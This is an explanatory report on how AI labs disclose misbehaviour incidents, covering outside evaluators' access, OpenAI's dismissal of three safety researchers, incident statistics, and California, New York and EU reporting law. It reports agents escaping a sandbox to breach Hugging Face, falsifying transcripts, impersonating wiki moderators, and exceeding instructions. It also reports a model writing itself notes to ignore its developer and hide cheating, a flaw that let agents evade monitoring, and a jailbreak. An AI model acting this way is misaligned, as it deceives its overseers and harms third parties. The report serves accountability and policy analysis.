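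Critics have questioned METR's independence too. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about funding better than concerns about friendships, which are common among people in AI safety. However, METR has published work that was awkward for Anthropic. After METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy.

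### The fight over publication

Before the summer's incidents, labs tightly controlled what evaluators published. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post.

Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately negotiating for strict control over publications. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

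Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, so it may well count as a new firm. If so, Anthropic could block a report by the company it is paying, at least for a while, despite what Amodei promised.

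The labs have reason to fear losing trade secrets, because an evaluator who has watched a model being trained knows things that a competitor would pay for. To prevent leaks, the parties discussed having lab employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But employees may speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator confined to a single lab can't compare it with others and depends more on its goodwill.

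It is also hard to protect secrets without hiding risks. The details of a model's training may be commercially valuable and also explain why it misbehaves. One person who knew about past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

The terms could be restrictive, as in an exercise published on 22 October. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, and they found a flaw that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

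OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The exercise probably made OpenAI's agents safer, but outside readers couldn't tell how bad the remaining findings were or whether the fixes worked.

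### The three dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees to explain records and mention things no document request would have covered. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

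Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that other employees would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

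OpenAI replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not describe the breach and said it generally kept employment matters private.

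The two sides may disagree less about the facts than about whether the conduct was wrong. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for sharing such information, even with an evaluator it has invited in. The post also quotes Korbak, who said publicly while still employed at OpenAI that he was unhappy with much of what it did and glad to be allowed to say so. This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated dissent, but it doesn't help establish whether he told METR more than he should have. Nobody has published evidence that would.

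The dismissals could weaken outside investigations whichever side is right. Employees who see METR's main contact escorted from the building and do not know what he did wrong will probably answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

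### OpenAI's four assessors

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. But on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, examines the agreements in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
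| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for results | One run only, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

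OpenAI did not choose only friendly assessors, since Transluce had recently exposed attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack public websites. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

Apollo negotiated the clearest terms on publication. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer's monitoring exercise. Apollo may publish claims based on employee interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so, but an employee who reveals an undisclosed incident may still give Apollo a lead that it can't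 publish.

The four agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. According to thezvi, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk to only some of its staff, and have not been asked to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers objected that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that while he was still at OpenAI, he heard evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked why they had to, given Altman's promise.

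Apollo's narrow assignment resembles the role for outsiders that OpenAI described earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which was to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. The assignment is built around four such claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. Testing a claim like that is valuable, but an assessor who is checking a list of claims may not come across an incident that the company has never mentioned.

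Anthropic has also limited what METR could publish. METR's November study concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers therefore cannot check METR's judgement.

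### A government tester's own accident

The UK AI Security Institute does not depend on AI labs for money or future business. It also published the most useful count of misbehaviour in 2026, although it was partly responsible for the accident that the count covered.

In the institute's faulty hacking test that July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic reported such actions in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone. If those 43 runs are among the institute's 122, the other models misbehaved in 1 of the remaining 79.

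| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Plausible range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| Other models | 79 | 1 | 1% | 0.2–7% |

The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with the standard Wilson formula, which suits small counts. If the runs are independent, intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate about 19 times in 20. The interval for Mythos 5 does not overlap with those for the other models, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

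Nobody could have worked this out from a list of the 19 actions. Readers might even have thought the problem was spread across the models, when almost all of it came from one.

An incident rate should also count only the runs in which an incident was possible. An agent with no internet access can't break into a stranger's server, so including its runs makes the rate look lower. Only about one in 52 of the transcripts that Anthropic scanned for further break-ins showed signs of internet access, so dividing its incidents by all the transcripts instead of just those would make its rate about 52 times lower. The institute's 122 runs came from the test that had gone wrong, which makes them a much better basis for a rate.

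In reporting this accident, the institute had much the same conflict of interest as a lab. It had set up the test, so it had a reason to blame the models rather than its own engineering. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, but both agree that its model, Mythos 5, was the most aggressive one tested. Their agreement despite these incentives is stronger evidence than either report would be alone.

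The institute is much weaker when it needs something from a lab. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings. The British government is not entirely neutral either, since it wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

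### What financial auditing suggests

Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for much longer, because listed companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books. The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work. Congress later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI evaluators would probably disqualify Accenture from assessing Anthropic while the two run a joint business.

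Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

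This supports Anthropic's view that a shared pool should eventually fund evaluators. But the experiment also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, so we can't tell which of the changes mattered most. A pool might achieve little if each lab could still pick its evaluator and decide whether to invite it back, a pressure METR felt despite having its own funding.

The repeated measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector can put another probe in the same chimney, but evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is aligned. The closest equivalent would be for two evaluators to work separately on the same transcripts and models. That would expose more secrets to more people, which the labs are already trying to avoid. It would also strain a small field. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

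If a company withholds records, its financial auditor's standard options are to issue a qualified opinion, which states what the auditor could not check, or to give no opinion at all. Apollo's right to explain OpenAI's redactions is similar. But a listed company can't easily refuse its auditor a document, because it needs an audit opinion to keep its shares trading, whereas OpenAI could refuse METR a transcript and lose little except goodwill.

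## What must labs report, and to whom?

OpenAI and Anthropic could set terms for outside investigators because no law gave those investigators a right of access. But California and the European Union already require labs to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The reports go to officials rather than the public, and the laws cover few of the incidents people argued about in 2026. Under California's law, OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face breach but not its agents' use of the German wiki.

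### The three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act builds on it. In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets precise deadlines. OpenAI has signed the whole code, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

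| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | A safety incident, on California's model | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
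| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
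| What the public sees | A yearly summary, without names, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty is tiny for a large lab. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million for a failure that would cost it at most $1 million in California. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

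SB 53 requires a lab to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but not to tell the company or agency its model broke into. Other laws may require that, particularly if the intrusion exposed personal data. SB 53 would not have shortened the long delay before Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The table below applies SB 53's definition to both cases.

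| What counts as a critical safety incident | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No | No |
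| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably | Probably not |

Nobody was injured in either case, so the provisions on model weights and loss of control don't apply. A model could escape its developer and run for weeks on stolen computers without meeting the loss-of-control test, as long as it injured no one.

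The provision on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list. The Hugging Face agents took two of the actions on that list when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

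On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the deaths or the billion dollars of damage occur, and the breach caused far less harm than that. On a broad reading, any harm is enough once a model has done one of the listed things. The broad reading has some support, because the definition sets no minimum for "harm" and a closing section of the statute calls for liberal interpretation. The narrow reading still seems better, since the scale of the damage is what makes the risk catastrophic.

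The provision on deception fits the breach best. It has five elements:

1. **A frontier model.** OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It has not published how much computing went into either, but models of that size very probably pass the threshold.
2. **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Agents falsified parts of some of their transcripts. The malicious code that one agent submitted under a harmless description doesn't count, because it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.
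3. **Subverting controls or monitoring.** Agents got out of their sandbox through software flaws, and exploiting a flaw isn't obviously deception. The altered transcripts fit better, because a false record makes monitoring less reliable, but nobody has established why the agents altered them.
4. **Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.** OpenAI could argue that it had designed the test to elicit hacking, so that getting round controls was the very thing it wanted to measure. But "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, which the hacking exercises were not meant to test.
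5. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The statute gives no baseline. The increase could be over earlier models, or over what the developer believed before the incident. An attack on a real company by some 700 cooperating agents is good evidence of an increase by either measure, although the damage was small.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach, but a competent lawyer could argue that it didn't. The case for a duty to report is weakest on whether the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls or merely broke through them.

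It is also unclear when the 15 days began. If "discovering" the incident means learning that the event happened, OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it realised that its own test had caused the breach, and its report was due by 4 August. But the company might have learned only later that agents had falsified transcripts, and on the reading above, the falsification makes the event reportable. An interpretation still more generous to the lab would start the 15 days when it concludes that an incident meets the legal definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it publishes to comply with SB 53, describes investigating incidents and then analysing whether it must report them. Under the most generous interpretation, a slow legal review could postpone a report indefinitely, which legislators can hardly have intended when they set a 15-day limit.

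It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. In July, The National asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told the bureau about the breach, and the FBI declined to comment.

### Why the wiki falls outside the law

The German wiki case fails mainly because the agents did not clearly deceive OpenAI. They posed as the wiki's moderators, but that deception was aimed at the people who ran the site. One could argue that the agents also deceived OpenAI by getting around its sandbox, since they made changes through a type of request normally used for reading. Even then, it would be hard to show that agents sharing answers to statistics questions materially increased catastrophic risk.

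The European code doesn't clearly cover the wiki either. As The Next Web explains, the code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and a neglected site full of agents' posts is neither. OpenAI's claim that it had no standard for reporting such behaviour was therefore mostly right about the wiki, but the company had signed a standard that might have covered Hugging Face.

When a lab chooses to discuss an incident, SB 53 bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. A prosecutor could call OpenAI's July description of a "highly isolated" test environment misleading, though OpenAI would presumably answer that its leaders had not yet understood what their staff had found.

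OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that labs should have to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well but leaves out the wiki, which anyone could edit and which held nothing confidential. A duty to monitor for incidents also would not, by itself, require labs to publish them.

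### What OpenAI promised to publish

OpenAI's voluntary framework of 16 September 2026 fills some of this gap, because it covers misalignment that harms nobody. Its deadlines of six and 12 business days apply only to the simpler cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that larger investigations, which have no deadline, generally involve other organisations. OpenAI may issue an early notice in these cases, but security concerns and legal duties can delay the details.

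OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki incident probably would have too, since the wiki belonged to someone else. Under the framework, OpenAI therefore promises to report quickly on cases that stay inside the company, but leaves the timing open for those that outsiders most need to know about.

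OpenAI also decides internally which cases to disclose. An employee who thinks the safety and alignment staff have wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

The six reports that accompanied the framework describe these incidents:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, including instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
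- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
- The model that made up earnings figures had first searched public code for other people's access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts.
- On two occasions, in October and January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites so that they could cite it or search for an image, without asking the user.
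- Models in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through Artifactory.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites so that others could fetch it, although their instructions limited them to local files.

SB 53 probably would not have required a report on any of these. The Astra summaries come closest to qualifying, because some of them contained instructions for the model to hide that it had cheated, which looks like deceiving the developer. But OpenAI would have had to report them only if they also showed an increase in catastrophic risk. The framework has therefore given the public information that the law would not have.

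The framework is much less useful for judging how complete OpenAI's record is. The company described the reports as an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI can also change or abandon the framework at any time. That would damage its reputation, but nobody could sue it just for missing the six-day deadline.

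### Other labs and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published an equivalent timetable for disclosing misalignment. Anthropic has issued detailed reports on its incidents, but at times of its own choosing. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

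The labs have similar legal duties. SB 53 requires every developer above the revenue threshold to publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A lab can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework more binding than a blog post but also gives the lab a reason to write it in general terms. OpenAI's framework commits it to investigating incidents and meeting legal deadlines, but does not repeat the promise to publish minor cases within 12 business days.

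The labs' commitments differ more in Europe. Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act itself, but it hasn't accepted the code's deadlines.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Neither account mentions a duty to disclose incidents. An auditor who reports only to the board might make a lab safer without informing the public.

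### Employees who report

An employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities that a lab has concealed an incident. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for doing so, or from using contracts to stop them. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

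The protection is strong for an employee who qualifies. If he shows that his report probably contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway. He can also recover his legal fees.

But the law protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, outside evaluators, or an ordinary engineer who notices something odd in a log. To be protected, an employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone suitable within the company, and must reasonably believe that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

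These provisions therefore don't protect employees who talk to METR or a journalist. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would have to rely on other grounds if the dispute was only about what they told outside safety organisations. An employee who reported the German wiki to the attorney general might not have been protected either, because keeping quiet about it probably didn't violate SB 53. The statute's vagueness helps such an employee a little, since he needs only a reasonable belief, and a reasonable person could easily misread so unclear a definition.

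California's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. It protects employees in any job who report to the government what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It does little for employees who report conduct that is alarming but legal.

### Audits, investigations and federal bills

An audit could find incidents that no employee reports. In 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to state how far they were involved in testing each new model, but does not require it to hire any.

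The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to doubt that those laws are enough. In September they called on the labs to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They added that the pact should not replace legislation.

So far, investigators have relied more on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices but mentions none under SB 53. Bonta may have preferred laws without SB 53's untested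 definition and $1 million limit.

Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That figure is an allegation, and it is unclear how he counted the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. If the case proceeds, a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, and some may become public, so the lawsuit could reveal more about the breach than a report under SB 53 would.

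The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is examining the whole industry. One of its officials confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The commission does not appear to have published any findings.

Congress has not created a general duty for labs to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July, would create one. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for developers who break the ban, according to Scripps News. Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber. Trump opposes slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

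### How aviation gets people to talk

Aviation has two separate systems for learning from mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots distrusted it because the same agency could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

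Accidents go through a public system instead. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, names the airline, and publishes its evidence and its view of the cause. Its reports on probable cause cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps finding out what went wrong separate from deciding who should pay.

Aviation has both confidential reporting and public investigation, which makes the weaknesses of each tolerable. Confidential reporting encourages candour because a pilot loses little by admitting a mistake. It does less for public trust, since readers can't check an anonymous account or tell how many pilots stayed silent. Public investigation does more for trust, but the people involved have good reason to consult a lawyer before they speak.

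California keeps labs' reports confidential, as aviation does with pilots' reports, but doesn't offer aviation's protection from punishment. A lab's report goes to a state office, which may pass it to other agencies, and SB 53 doesn't prevent the attorney general from suing over what the report describes. The lab therefore has reason to admit as little as possible, and the public still can't read the report. Removing names may not hide which lab filed a report, because there are only a few leading labs, compared with thousands of airline pilots. Anyone who read an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would know whose agents they were.

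A system closer to NASA's would take reports from individual engineers. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May could have told a neutral body without accusing his employer of anything, and that body could have warned other labs. The body would need technical staff who could recognise an important report, and engineers would need a promise that neither the state nor their employer would punish them for filing one.

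### Should labs have to disclose incidents?

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary disclosure lets labs choose which incidents to disclose. The California Legislature made a version of this argument in SB 53, finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. A duty would also stop a candid lab from looking worse than a silent rival, and common definitions would let readers compare the two. OpenAI itself wrote in September that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

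The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 53, complained that the duty would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The break-ins of 2026 have weakened that objection considerably because they were real. The statute's flaw is that it covers too few of them.

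A law could require labs to report quickly what a model did and explain the cause later. This would address a better objection to fast reports, which is that they will often be wrong. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins within six weeks, so a report filed after 15 days would have given officials the mistaken one. A lab can usually establish what its model did long before it knows why, and SB 53 allows it to amend a report.

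A reporting duty that begins only when a lab discovers a problem might also discourage labs from reading their logs. Requiring them to keep logs and search them regularly would help, and so would audits like those Illinois has introduced.

The hardest part of writing reporting rules may be defining their terms. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law partly because it leaves terms such as "severe risk" undefined. It compares "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, whose key terms were still unsettled four years after it passed. The institute also warns that a federal law might override state laws before its own rules were ready, which would leave labs with fewer duties than they have now.

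A broader definition than SB 53's would catch more incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that "did or could have caused harm", whereas most of SB 53's definition requires harm to have occurred. But requiring labs to publish every near miss might flood readers with trivial cases and teach attackers which tricks work.

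The strongest case is for treating the two kinds of event differently, as aviation does. Labs could report internal near misses in confidence to a neutral body. When an agent reaches someone else's system without permission, the lab should have to tell the owner promptly and publish a short notice with the date, what the agent did and when staff noticed. Such a notice would reveal few secrets, and in the German wiki case a single paragraph in June would have been enough.
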